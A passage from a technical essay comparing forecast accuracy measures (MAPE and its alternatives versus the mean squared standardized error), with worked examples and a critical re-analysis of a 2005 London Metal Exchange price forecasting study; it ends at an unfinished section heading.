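This penalty can favour forecasts of zero even for products that usually sell. For example, if a product sells four units on 75% of days and none on the rest, its mean sales are 3. A forecast of 4 has an error of 0 on days with sales and 4 on days without, or 1.00 on average. A forecast of 0 has an error of 1 on days with sales and 0 on days without, so its average is lower, at 0.75. West warns that the simple penalty can be too strong and suggests alternatives that stop growing, such as the smaller of 1 and the forecast. With that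 penalty, the forecast of 4 would have an average error of only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the forecast of 0.

### The need for a true zero

Even when all outcomes are positive, a percentage error is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the quantity. An amount in dollars meets this condition, but a temperature in Celsius does not, because zero degrees is just the freezing point of water. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives temperature as the standard example of a scale on which percentage errors make no sense.

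Triantafyllopoulos's control-chart paper, for example, uses a model of wandering levels to forecast five temperatures in the production of a plastic mould. Over the first 180 observations, the MSSE entries lay between 0.86 and 1.16. The table gives the other results, and its last column shows roughly what the MAPE would be after adding 273.15 to every reading, which converts the readings to kelvins if the original scale was Celsius.

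| Temperature | Mean reading | Mean absolute error | MAPE | Approximate MAPE after adding 273.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 208.2 | 1.38 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Second | 153.6 | 0.90 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Third | 53.1 | 4.45 | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Fourth | −22.7 | 3.32 | unavailable | 1.3% |
| Fifth | 16.1 | 0.95 | 5.9% | 0.3% |

The second and fifth temperatures have almost the same error in degrees, but the fifth has ten times the MAPE because its readings are closer to the scale's zero. The fourth has no MAPE because its readings are negative. Triantafyllopoulos, following Chatfield, omits the MAPE in such cases.

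If the zero of the temperature scale moves and the model's starting level moves with it, the forecasts and the readings shift by the same amount. The forecast errors therefore stay the same, as do the mean absolute errors and the MSSE, but every percentage changes. Even the percentages in kelvins are not very useful. Kelvins have a true zero, but someone making plastic moulds has no interest in how an error compares with the distance from absolute zero.

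The first two percentages are doubtful for another reason. The second temperature had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 over these 180 observations, so always forecasting its average would have given a mean absolute error of no more than 0.15. The model's was 0.90, probably because its first forecast was zero. A single error of 153.6, or 100%, adds 0.85 to the mean absolute error over 180 forecasts and 0.56 percentage points to the MAPE. Without that first error, the second temperature's MAPE would be about 0.03% instead of 0.6%, and the first's would be about 0.1%.

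The same paper forecasts daily changes in the prices of four metals. Because changes can be negative, it reports mean absolute errors, such as \$45 a tonne for copper, and no MAPE. But adding today's price to a forecast of tomorrow's change gives a forecast of tomorrow's price with the same error, and a MAPE can be computed for the price. Whether a forecast has a MAPE can therefore depend on whether the analyst states it as a change or as a price.

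### Forecasts for several series and their total

Businesses often need forecasts for several series and for their sum, such as the sales of two shops and their combined sales. They usually want the separate forecasts to add up to the forecast of the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows that this requirement conflicts with minimizing the MAPE.

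Its example has two series, each with a gamma distribution with density $y\,e^{-y}$. Dividing this density by $y$ gives $e^{-y}$, the density of an exponential distribution with median $\log 2\approx0.69$. This median is the best forecast for each series under the MAPE. The two forecasts add up to 1.39, but the best forecast of the total depends on the correlation between the series.

| Measure | Best forecast for each series | Sum of the two | Best for total, correlation −0.66 | Best for total, uncorrelated | Best for total, correlation 0.78 |
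|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.42 |
| MAPE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

If the series are uncorrelated, the best forecast of the total under the MAPE is almost twice the sum of the best separate forecasts. The total varies less relative to its size than its parts do, so the MAPE lowers its forecast less. Only the squared error makes the best forecast of the total equal the sum of the best separate forecasts in general, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

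### Three alternatives

The symmetric MAPE divides the error by the average of the outcome and the forecast:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^N\frac{2\,|y_t-f_t|}{|y_t|+|f_t|}.$$

The symmetric absolute percentage error stays the same when the outcome and the forecast are exchanged, so Makridakis's two cases both give 40%. For a lognormal variable, the best forecast under this measure is the median, so the downward pull also disappears. But unlike the ordinary absolute percentage error, it is not symmetric for a fixed outcome. With an outcome of 100, a forecast of 90 gives 10.5% and a forecast of 110 gives 9.5%. If the outcome is zero, every positive forecast gives 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 1,000.

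The measure also has several definitions. Some leave out the absolute values in the denominator, so the measure can be negative or infinite. Hyndman found incorrect statements about its range in several of the original papers and could not reproduce the published M3 forecasting competition results with any of the definitions.

A second alternative, often called the weighted MAPE, divides the total absolute error by the total volume:

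$$\frac{\sum_t|y_t-f_t|}{\sum_t y_t}.$$

The weighted MAPE can still be computed when a single observation is zero, and it is still a percentage that a manager can understand. Its denominator is the same for every model, so on a given series it ranks models exactly as the mean absolute error does. Over a long record, it therefore favours forecasts of the median, which is zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days. If the product sells ten units on 40% of days, always forecasting zero gives a weighted MAPE of 100%, while always forecasting the mean of four gives 120%. Periods with high volume also dominate the total, and the data must still be on a scale with a true zero.

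Hyndman and Koehler propose the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the absolute counterpart of the mean squared scaled error. It divides the mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of the no-change forecast on the training data. It has no units, allows zeros and negative values, and does not change when the zero of the scale moves, so it would have worked for all five mould temperatures. Franses (2015) adds in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that MASE fits the standard tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, unlike various other criteria.

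The MASE also has weaknesses. Its denominator is calculated from the training period, so if a market later becomes twice as volatile, the no-change forecast itself scores about 2. The score is huge if the series barely moved in training, and undefined if it never moved. The MASE also favours the median, so it has the same problem with products that seldom sell. It is harder to explain to a manager too, because "0.9 times the error of the no-change forecast in training" is less familiar than "5%".

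The example with outcomes of 50 and 150 shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the expected score of three forecasts, assuming for the MASE that successive outcomes are independent.

| Measure | Forecast 50 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Weighted MAPE | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| MASE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean squared error | 71 | 50 | 71 |

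Only the squared error favours the mean. The three forecasts score equally on the weighted MAPE and the MASE, because every number between 50 and 150 is a median of this distribution.

### The case for keeping the MAPE

One defence of the absolute percentage error is that its pull towards low forecasts is a fault only if the user wanted something else. If missing by 10% is equally bad whether sales are 50 or 150, then the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is the right one, even though it is well below the mean. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, argues that the best point forecast from a given forecast distribution generally depends on the measure. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance how their forecasts will be scored, or asking them for a particular quantity, such as the mean, and choosing a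 measure for which that quantity is the best forecast.

I find this defence sound but narrow.

It covers users whose costs are proportional to the percentage error, but few MAPE users have checked whether theirs are. Gneiting advises businesses to reconsider the measure because it supports "severe underforecasts". The studies of dynamic linear models also use the MAPE to score the mean of the forecast distribution, which is the best forecast under squared error. The lognormal figures show that this mismatch has almost no effect for daily prices, but for volatile sales the MAPE would penalize an honest forecast of the mean.

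Another defence is that the choice of measure seldom changes the ranking of methods. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* tests this in a large empirical study and finds only small discrepancies between the common measures. Bao and colleagues offer a partial counterexample. They compared three methods of forecasting up to 18 months ahead with support vector regression, a machine-learning technique. On 111 monthly business series, the method that predicts all the months at once came first under the symmetric MAPE and the MASE but last under the MAPE. Most of the differences between the three methods on these series were not statistically significant, though, so the reversal may be largely noise. On two sets of simulated series, the same method came first under all three measures.

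Hyndman, a leading critic of the MAPE, writes that whether symmetry matters "depends entirely on the problem", and still prefers the original MAPE to the symmetric one where it makes sense, with the MASE as the other option. The objections above are all weak for a positive series with a true zero, values far from zero and small relative uncertainty, such as a daily metal price.

### Recent guidance and practice

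The MAPE is still commonly used where these conditions do not hold. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, papers at leading machine-learning conferences, including prize-winning ones, use flawed evaluations, and some apply the MAPE as a generic error measure to series it clearly does not suit.

The debate about repairs also continues. Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, ran a special feature on the symmetric MAPE in its third issue of 2025. Hyndman (2025), in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, retold the history of the asymmetry, forty years after Armstrong noted it. Slawek Smyl proposed another version, the "sparse-proof" msMAPE, for non-negative series that have large values or many zeros. In a comment on the proposal, Kolassa called for simulations to find out how any error measure behaves in different situations. Gneiting's simulation, in which the pessimist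 won, is a good argument for that advice.

In the same issue, Joost van der Haar, Yves Sagaert and Robert Boute report a study of three Belgian food companies in which better forecasts did not necessarily lead to better inventory decisions. For the smoother series, predicting the best order quantity directly could cut costs substantially. A company that can estimate what it costs to run out of stock or hold too much can score its forecasts by that cost instead of a percentage error.

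## Why the two measures can rank models in opposite orders

The MSSE and the MAPE start from the same errors, so for a simple case a formula connects them. Take one series whose values stay near a level $L$, and a model that states the same standard deviation $s$ at every step. The MSSE is then the mean squared error divided by $s^2$, and the MAPE is roughly the mean absolute error (MAE) divided by $L$. Write $c$ for the ratio of the root mean squared error (RMSE) to the MAE. Then

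$$\text{MSSE}=\left(\frac{\text{RMSE}}{s}\right)^2=\left(\frac{c\times\text{MAE}}{s}\right)^2\approx\left(\frac{c\times\text{MAPE}\times L}{s}\right)^2,$$

with the MAPE as a fraction. For normal errors with mean zero, $c=\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. The ratio cannot fall below 1, its value when all the errors have the same size.

The MAPE does not depend on $s$, while the MSSE depends only on how large the errors are relative to $s$. Better forecasts can therefore have a worse MSSE. If a model has an MSSE of one, the ideal value, and its errors shrink by a fifth while $s$ stays the same, its MAPE also falls by a fifth, but its MSSE moves away from the ideal to 0.64.

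### Two models at level 100

Suppose a series varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 5. Model A predicts most of this variation, so its errors have a standard deviation of only 1, but its stated standard deviation is 0.7. Model B always forecasts 100, with a correctly stated standard deviation of 5. If the errors are normal, model A has the lower mean absolute percentage error (about 0.8%, against 4% for model B), but model B has the lower mean squared standardized error (1, against about 2 for model A).

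| Model | Actual standard deviation of errors | Stated standard deviation | MSSE | MAPE | Nominal 95% interval | Outcomes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 2.04 | 0.8% | ±1.4 | 83% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.0% | ±9.8 | 95% |

Model B has the better MSSE, and model A has the better MAPE. Model A is the better starting point because multiplying its stated standard deviation by 1.43 would bring its MSSE to one without changing its point forecasts. Rescaling B's stated standard deviation would not reduce its forecast errors. Even before the correction, A also has the better logarithmic score, which takes into account both the error and the stated uncertainty.

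Readers can also use the formula to estimate the stated uncertainty from published results. For A, $s\approx1.25\times0.008\times100/\sqrt{2.04}=0.7$. This works only if the level and the stated uncertainty are roughly constant over the record.

### Stated uncertainty

The share-price runs with different values of $\beta$ showed that identical forecasts can have very different MSSEs. The same can happen in the single-level model. With an observation noise variance of 2 and a level variance of 1, the filter settles to a multiplier of 0.5 and a forecast variance of 4. Quadrupling both variances and the starting variance leaves the multiplier and every point forecast unchanged but raises the forecast variance to 16. Both versions therefore have the same MAPE, but if the original variances are right, their expected MSSEs are 1 and 0.25. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics*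 (2015) notes the same difficulty in an early method of estimating noise from a filter's errors, where the multiplier can be correct even when both noise covariances are far from their true values.

Some modellers use this separation deliberately. *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* (2025) predicts whole distributions at unsampled points for nuclear safety studies. The overall variance scale does not affect these predictions, so the paper chooses the other settings first. It then sets the scale to the average of the squared leave-one-out errors, each divided by the variance the model states when the scale is one. This average is an MSSE, and multiplying the stated variances by it makes the MSSE on the same data exactly one. An MSSE of one is therefore evidence for the model only if it comes from new data.

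### Different best point forecasts

The two measures can rank forecasters in opposite orders even when the forecasters know the true distribution, because the MAPE favors forecasts below the mean. Suppose, as in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, that the next value has the density $y\,e^{-y}$, whose mean and variance are both 2. One forecaster predicts the mean, and another predicts 0.69, the best forecast under the MAPE. Both state a variance of 2.

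The first model has an expected MSSE of 1 and an expected percentage error of 127%. The second has an expected percentage error of 69%, but its bias of 1.31 raises its expected MSSE to $(2+1.31^2)/2\approx1.85$.

In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis investigates the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome as a remedy for this downward pull. In this example, the expected square of that logarithm is 0.72 for the forecast of 2 and 1.27 for the forecast of 0.69, so it ranks the two forecasts in the same order as the MSSE. The forecast that minimizes it is 1.53, which is still below the mean but much closer to it than 0.69 is.

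### Different weights on different days

The MSSE weights each squared error by $1/Q_t$, and the MAPE weights each absolute error by $1/y_t$. A model that does well on days with a low forecast variance may do badly on days with a low price.

Suppose a price is near 100 on quiet days and near 50 on turbulent ones, and each kind makes up half the record. Models C and D both state a standard deviation of 1 on quiet days and 4 on turbulent days. The actual standard deviations of their errors differ:

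| Model | Quiet days | Turbulent days | MSSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 5 | 1.28 | 4.4% |
| D | 1.5 | 4 | 1.63 | 3.8% |

D's extra half unit of error on quiet days raises its MSSE more than C's extra unit on turbulent days raises C's, because the stated variance is 16 times smaller on quiet days. The turbulent days matter more for the MAPE. If the price were 100 throughout, D would still have the lower MAPE, but by a smaller margin (2.2% against C's 2.4%).

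*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives a similar example for forecasts of shares that add up to one. The true average shares are 45%, 45% and 10%, and one forecaster predicts 49%, 49% and 2%. This forecaster beats a rival on squared error but loses on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between distributions and roughly divides each squared error by the forecast share. The forecast for the third share is eight percentage points too low, which is a small error in absolute terms but large relative to the 2% forecast.

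### Squares and absolute values

Squaring gives rare large errors much more influence on the MSSE than on the MAPE. Suppose two models forecast a series near 100, both with a forecast standard deviation of 1. One is off by exactly 1 every day. The other is off by 0.5 on 95% of days and by 5 on the rest. The steady model has an MSSE of 1.00 and a MAPE of 1.0%, while the erratic one has an MSSE of 1.49 and a MAPE of 0.7%.

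Which treatment is better depends on the distribution of the errors. *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (Hodson, 2022) explains that, for independent errors with a common distribution, the most likely model is the one with the lowest squared error if the errors are normal, or the lowest absolute error if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. When Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error was optimal for normal errors, he let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice because real observations include outliers.

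In the link formula, this difference appears in $c$. Laplace errors have $c=\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so their MSSE is 27% higher than that of normal errors with the same MAPE, level and stated standard deviation. Real series can differ by more. Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison forecast quarterly US investment and changes in business inventories, with mean absolute errors of 6.72 and 6.86 and mean squared errors of 111 and 67. These give $c$ of about 1.57 for investment and 1.19 for inventories. With equal stated variances, the investment series would have had a much higher MSSE despite its slightly smaller mean absolute error.

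### Correlation between series

The MAPE treats each series by itself, whereas the MSSE also depends on whether the errors move together as the model expects. Suppose two models forecast two series near 100, and both state variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The first model's errors match this exactly, so its MSSE is (1, 1) and its MAPE is 0.8% on both series. The second model's errors are 10% smaller but uncorrelated. Its MAPE is 0.7% on both series, but with a symmetric square root its MSSE is

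$$\frac{0.9^2}{1-0.8^2}=2.25$$

for both entries. Standardizing each series separately would give 0.81, so the high value comes entirely from the wrong correlation.

### When accuracy and the MSSE agree

A correct model should do well on both kinds of measure, because its point forecast and stated covariance are the true mean and covariance given the past. The simulations by Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison confirm this. They generated 1,000 pairs of series under each of three designs. The first series in each pair had a wandering level, and the second had a wandering level, a trend or a seasonal pattern, depending on the design. The noise terms of the two series had variances of 1 and 5 and a correlation of 0.89.

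They compared the model that generated the data with two approximations. One is their own flexible model, which estimates the noise covariance as data arrive. The other is the restrictive model that forces both series to have the same structure.

| Second series | Model | MSSE | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Generating | 0.998, 1.022 | 2.342, 7.894 | 1.208, 2.238 |
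| Level | Flexible | 0.905, 1.045 | 2.536, 7.975 | 1.521, 2.249 |
| Level | Restrictive | 1.009, 1.075 | 2.556, 8.635 | 1.259, 2.348 |
| Trend | Generating | 0.996, 0.993 | 2.569, 11.221 | 1.274, 2.614 |
| Trend | Flexible | 0.913, 1.057 | 3.407, 13.017 | 1.399, 2.784 |
| Trend | Restrictive | 1.113, 1.075 | 3.835, 16.105 | 1.552, 3.170 |
| Seasonal | Generating | 0.982, 0.994 | 2.361, 7.856 | 1.224, 2.218 |
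| Seasonal | Flexible | 1.054, 0.953 | 2.373, 7.897 | 1.228, 2.235 |
| Seasonal | Restrictive | 1.186, 2.829 | 2.450, 200.963 | 1.259, 10.755 |

The study reports squared and absolute errors but not the MAPE, which would have meant little because the simulated series start near zero and can be negative. The table is therefore evidence about point accuracy and the MSSE, and only indirectly about the MAPE.

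The generating model has the lowest squared error in all six comparisons, and its MSSE is always the closest to one, within about 0.02. Both measures favour the flexible approximation over the restrictive one in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the first series when both series have wandering levels, where the restrictive model's MSSE is much closer to one (1.009 against 0.905) but its squared error is 0.8% higher. On the second series, its squared error is 8% higher.

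Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison favour the restrictive model in this design, which is hard to justify from the squared errors. The MSSE entries are also a weak basis for that preference, because each one mixes the errors of both series. Their sum has a target of 2 and is 1.95 for the flexible model and 2.08 for the restrictive one. The total therefore slightly favours the flexible model, though partly because one of its entries is above target and the other below, so the deviations offset each other.

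The printed absolute errors support their verdict on the first series, at 1.259 for the restrictive model and 1.521 for the flexible one. But 1.521 looks like a misprint, because it implies a ratio $c$ of 1.05, while the other 17 ratios in the table lie between 1.24 and 1.32. If two digits were swapped and the value should be 1.251, the ratio would be 1.27, the same as for the other two models on that series, and the flexible model would have the smaller absolute error too.

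The reason for the generating model's clear win applies to a whole family of accuracy measures. Statisticians call a measure consistent for the mean if forecasting the true mean gives the lowest expected score. Gneiting gives the general form of such measures,

$$\phi(y)-\phi(f)-\phi'(f)(y-f),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function. Choosing $\phi(x)=x^2$ gives the squared error. Choosing $\phi(x)=-\log x$ for a positive series gives $y/f-\log(y/f)-1$, which economists often use for volatility forecasts. The true mean wins under all of them, but two wrong forecasts can change places. If the true mean is 100, the squared error prefers a forecast of 60 to one of 145, while the volatility measure prefers 145.

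Patton (2019) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all these measures rank two forecasts alike if both models are correct and free from estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. When any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the measure. When they all hold and the outcomes are also symmetrically distributed, squared and absolute errors rank the forecasts alike in a long enough record.

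Real forecasts rarely meet these conditions. In Patton's comparison of US inflation forecasts, the Federal Reserve staff beat a survey of professional forecasters on squared error, and the professionals beat a survey of consumers. These rankings reversed under consistent measures that penalize errors in one direction more heavily. The ranking also depended on the measure for some pairs of individual professionals, but held across a range of measures for others. Patton concludes that forecasters need to know the exact measure in advance, and that asking them for the mean, one of the two options Gneiting recommends, is not enough.

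Different measures can rank imperfect forecasts in the same order. If the true mean is 100, a forecast of 101 has a better expected score than one of 103 under every measure that is consistent for the mean. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) studies when one forecast of the mean beats another under all such measures.

The MSSE is outside this family because its target is one, not the lowest possible value. Even under Patton's conditions, two models that differ in accuracy can both have an expected MSSE of one, so which model's MSSE is closer to one in a finite sample depends on chance.

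The disagreement can also be much larger than the small discrepancies that *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found between measures of point accuracy, because a wrong stated variance can multiply the MSSE by any factor. An analyst can test whether wrong variances explain the disagreement by multiplying each model's stated variances by its MSSE on an early part of the record, then recomputing the MSSE on the rest. Model A would then have an MSSE of about one, as B does, and would rank first because its errors are smaller.

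## The metals study in which the two measures disagreed

The two measures disagreed widely in the metals study, where the model with the preferred standardized errors had percentage errors about four to seven times those of the most accurate model. Triantafyllopoulos published the study in the *Journal of Forecasting* in 2007 and posted the preprint online in 2008. The data are the London Metal Exchange's official spot prices of aluminium, copper, lead and zinc, in US dollars per tonne, for the 210 trading days from 4 January to 31 October 2005.

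### Choosing among twenty autoregressions

Triantafyllopoulos first fitted vector autoregressions with one to ten lags, each in a fixed and a time-varying version. Every lag adds 16 coefficients, so the largest models had 160 coefficients to estimate from 840 prices. The models have no constant term, so each forecast is a weighted sum of recent prices. For the time-varying versions, Triantafyllopoulos used the lowest workable discount factor, because the symmetric square root of the forecast covariance became difficult to compute at lower values.

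Each cell below lists aluminium, copper, lead and zinc in that order.

| Lags | Fixed: MSSE | Fixed: MAPE (%) | Discount factor | Time-varying: MSSE | Time-varying: MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6, 16.8, 7.7, 18.4 | 3.3, 7.1, 14.3, 5.7 | 0.10 | 2.43, 1.76, 0.62, 1.85 | 5.9, 5.3, 8.4, 7.6 |
| 2 | 19.6, 16.0, 11.9, 10.3 | 8.1, 22.6, 20.1, 10.1 | 0.35 | 1.30, 1.74, 1.23, 1.82 | 6.5, 5.7, 11.6, 9.5 |
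| 3 | 11.8, 23.7, 9.9, 9.1 | 58.5, 34.5, 48.0, 24.6 | 0.65 | 2.25, 3.15, 2.22, 2.18 | 7.4, 5.3, 13.2, 10.8 |
| 4 | 40.0, 54.9, 28.4, 19.2 | 15.9, 10.3, 23.5, 16.1 | 0.60 | 1.39, 1.80, 1.21, 1.33 | 10.1, 7.2, 17.9, 14.7 |
| 5 | 18.6, 16.6, 15.5, 12.6 | 20.3, 7.6, 39.2, 24.8 | 0.70 | 1.43, 2.27, 1.65, 1.68 | 11.4, 7.9, 20.8, 17.1 |
| 6 | 24.9, 19.1, 14.6, 17.8 | 20.6, 13.4, 32.0, 19.7 | 0.75 | 1.83, 2.71, 1.68, 1.76 | 13.2, 8.9, 24.3, 19.7 |
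| 7 | 21.7, 38.1, 14.6, 14.2 | 33.0, 9.2, 42.2, 49.0 | 0.75 | 1.37, 2.04, 1.19, 1.53 | 14.8, 10.1, 28.0, 22.3 |
| 8 | 29.0, 35.9, 11.3, 16.4 | 51.5, 32.5, 81.2, 56.3 | 0.80 | 2.13, 2.90, 1.64, 1.91 | 16.8, 11.1, 32.6, 24.9 |
| 9 | 40.2, 53.8, 12.2, 19.7 | 39.3, 18.4, 41.6, 41.1 | 0.95 | 14.04, 21.01, 6.72, 8.71 | 20.7, 12.4, 35.2, 28.4 |
| 10 | 46.8, 49.9, 16.2, 24.0 | 61.1, 30.6, 75.1, 69.4 | 0.90 | 4.27, 7.54, 3.64, 5.63 | 20.5, 12.4, 39.1, 29.6 |

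Letting the coefficients vary over time brought all 40 MSSE entries closer to one and lowered the MAPE in 35 of 40 cases. Triantafyllopoulos calls the time-varying models' performance remarkable compared with that of the fixed ones.

But much of the improvement in the MSSE came from wider stated uncertainty. With one lag, drift raised the MAPE for aluminium from 3.3% to 5.9% but cut its MSSE entry from 6.6 to 2.4. The time-varying models with nine and ten lags have almost the same percentage errors as each other on both aluminium and copper, but their MSSE entries differ widely. The entries for aluminium and copper are 14.0 and 21.0 with nine lags and a discount factor of 0.95, and 4.3 and 7.5 with ten lags and a discount factor of 0.90.

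Triantafyllopoulos looked for a time-varying model with few lags, a discount factor that was not too low, an MSSE near one and a low MAPE. The chosen model had two lags and a discount factor of 0.35.

The one-lag model has half as many coefficients and a lower MAPE on all four metals, including 8.4% compared with 11.6% for lead. The two-lag model has the higher discount factor, and its MSSE is closer to one on all four metals, although the margins for copper and zinc are only 0.02 and 0.03. Each model is therefore better on two of the four criteria, and Triantafyllopoulos gives no weights for them. A reader who cared mainly about accuracy could have applied the same criteria and chosen the one-lag model.

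### The comparison with two simpler models

In the second stage, Triantafyllopoulos compared the two-lag model with two others. One is a matrix-variate dynamic linear model, which gives each metal a level and a slope that both change over time and requires all four metals to have this same structure. The other, discount weighted regression, forecasts the last price plus a drift $\psi_t$ that follows a random walk:

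$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\psi_t+\epsilon_t,\qquad \psi_t=\psi_{t-1}+\zeta_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ and $\zeta_t$ are noise. The results are below, again in the order aluminium, copper, lead and zinc.

| Model | MSSE | Sum of MSSE | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying autoregression, two lags | 1.296, 1.743, 1.228, 1.822 | 6.09 | 6.5, 5.7, 11.6, 9.5 |
| Matrix-variate model | 1.306, 2.436, 0.984, 1.887 | 6.61 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.5 |
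| Discount weighted regression | 2.202, 1.610, 1.590, 1.868 | 7.27 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.7 |

Triantafyllopoulos considers all three sets of results reasonable and calls the autoregression the best on the MSSE for every metal except lead. That is wrong for copper, where discount weighted regression's 1.610 is closer to one than the autoregression's 1.743. The autoregression is closest to one only for aluminium and zinc, by 0.01 and 0.05. Both margins are smaller than the standard deviation of a single entry due to chance, which is about 0.10, so neither means much.

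It is also hard to attribute the MSSE entries to particular metals. The symmetric square root mixes the metals' errors, and Triantafyllopoulos reports estimated noise correlations close to one between aluminium and the other metals. (In the later volatility study, Triantafyllopoulos found that the correlations between the same metals' returns were not very high.)

The sum of the entries avoids this problem because it is the same for every square root. Its target is 4, and the autoregression comes closest. That gives Triantafyllopoulos's preference some support, but the autoregression had an advantage. Triantafyllopoulos chose it from twenty models using the same 210 days, partly because of its MSSE, and reports no similar search for the other two.

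On the MAPE there is no contest. Discount weighted regression has the smallest errors on all four metals, and the autoregression has the largest.

### Eleven of the twelve values are too high

The more serious problem is that all three models underestimate the uncertainty in their forecasts. Eleven of the twelve MSSE entries are above the 95% band of 0.81 to 1.19 for a correct model with normal errors. The exception is the matrix-variate model's 0.984 for lead.

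The sums lead to the same conclusion. They should fall between 3.6 and 4.4, but they exceed the target of 4 by 52%, 65% and 82%. The errors were therefore about 23%, 29% and 35% larger than the models' stated uncertainty implied.

Heavy tails would account for some of these values. *A Motif-Based Framework for Decomposing Risk Spillovers* (2026) reports excess kurtosis ranging from 2.0 for zinc to 3.2 for copper in daily returns on the same four metals from 2010 to 2025. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardized returns minus 3, so it is zero for a normal distribution. If the standardized errors had copper's excess kurtosis, their squares would have a variance of 5.2 instead of 2, and the band would widen to 0.69 to 1.31. The autoregression's entries for aluminium and lead and the matrix-variate model's entry for aluminium would then fall inside the band. The remaining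 eight entries, all 1.59 or higher, would still fall outside it.

Multiplying all of a model's stated variances by a single factor would bring its sum to 4. The factor is 1.82 for discount weighted regression and 1.52 for the autoregression. This would not change the percentage errors, which are 1.3% to 1.7% for discount weighted regression and 5.7% to 11.6% for the autoregression.

For lead, the earlier formula linking the MSSE and the MAPE gives the autoregression a stated standard deviation of about 13% of the price, against 1.7% for discount weighted regression. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes normal errors, a steady price and a constant stated uncertainty, and ignores the mixing of the metals.

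At a lead price of \$970 a tonne, the autoregression's 95% interval for the next day would then run from about \$720 to \$1,220, while discount weighted regression's would run from about \$938 to \$1,002. *2005 Commodity Market Wrap-Up* (Garino, 2006) gives lead's price range for 2005 as \$824 to \$1,156. The autoregression's one-day interval was thus wider than the whole year's price range, yet the model's stated uncertainty was still too small for its errors.

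### Estimating a no-change benchmark

The metals study did not include the no-change forecast. Kwas and Rubaszek (2021) describe this forecast in *Forecasting Commodity Prices* as the customary benchmark for commodity prices, and Triantafyllopoulos calls it the usual strategy in the control-chart paper, which covers the same metals and months.

Kwas and Rubaszek recommend adding forecasts based on futures prices at short horizons. At a horizon of one day, these would hardly differ from a forecast of no change. The Northern Miner's *Daily Metal Prices (April 18, 2005)* (2005) lists copper on 11 April 2005 at \$3,473.50 for immediate delivery and \$3,315 for delivery in three months. The difference implies a fall of \$2.50 a day, or 0.07%, if spread evenly over about 63 trading days.

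The control-chart paper provides data for estimating the no-change errors. In it, Triantafyllopoulos forecast daily price changes and reported the mean absolute errors in dollars for the first 150 days. The corresponding price forecasts have the same dollar errors, so dividing these mean errors by a typical price approximates the MAPE.

The table uses The Northern Miner's average cash prices for 5 to 11 April. As a check, it also gives the average size of eight actual daily changes. Four are from that week and four are from The Northern Miner's *Daily Metal Prices (October 10, 2005)*, which covers 27 September to 3 October.

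| Metal | Mean absolute error | Average price in April | Estimated no-change MAPE | Average of eight actual changes | Two-lag autoregression's MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | \$18.9 | \$1,951 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Copper | \$45.2 | \$3,419 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Lead | \$14.6 | \$990 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| Zinc | \$19.1 | \$1,345 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 9.5% |

These estimates are approximate because they depend on the price level, which changed during the year. At zinc's lowest price of 2005, which Garino gives as 53 cents a pound (about \$1,170 a tonne), the estimate for zinc would be 1.6% instead of 1.4%.

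The dollar errors also come from a model that is not quite the no-change forecast. It adds a running average of past changes to the last price. Under the control-chart paper's formulas, the weight $A$ on the latest change settles at 0.38 or more, whatever the discount factor. If daily changes are in fact uncorrelated, with mean zero and constant variance, this average only adds noise. The error variance is then

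$$\frac{2}{2-A}\ge 1.24$$

times that of the no-change forecast, so typical errors are at least 11% larger. The true no-change errors were therefore probably a little smaller than the estimates. Later data fit this too. The daily returns in *A Motif-Based Framework for Decomposing Risk Spillovers* have standard deviations of 1.2% to 1.5% for these metals. With normal returns, that would mean average daily moves of about 1.0% to 1.2%.

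The gap remains large under all of these refinements. The autoregression's percentage errors are about four to eight times the estimates, so a trader who repeated yesterday's price would have done far better. Triantafyllopoulos concludes that the time-varying autoregression can forecast with good accuracy, which is hard to accept for these metals. Discount weighted regression's errors are 1.1 to 1.3 times the estimates, so it was about as accurate as a no-change forecast, with no sign that it did better.

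### A drift model that did well on both measures

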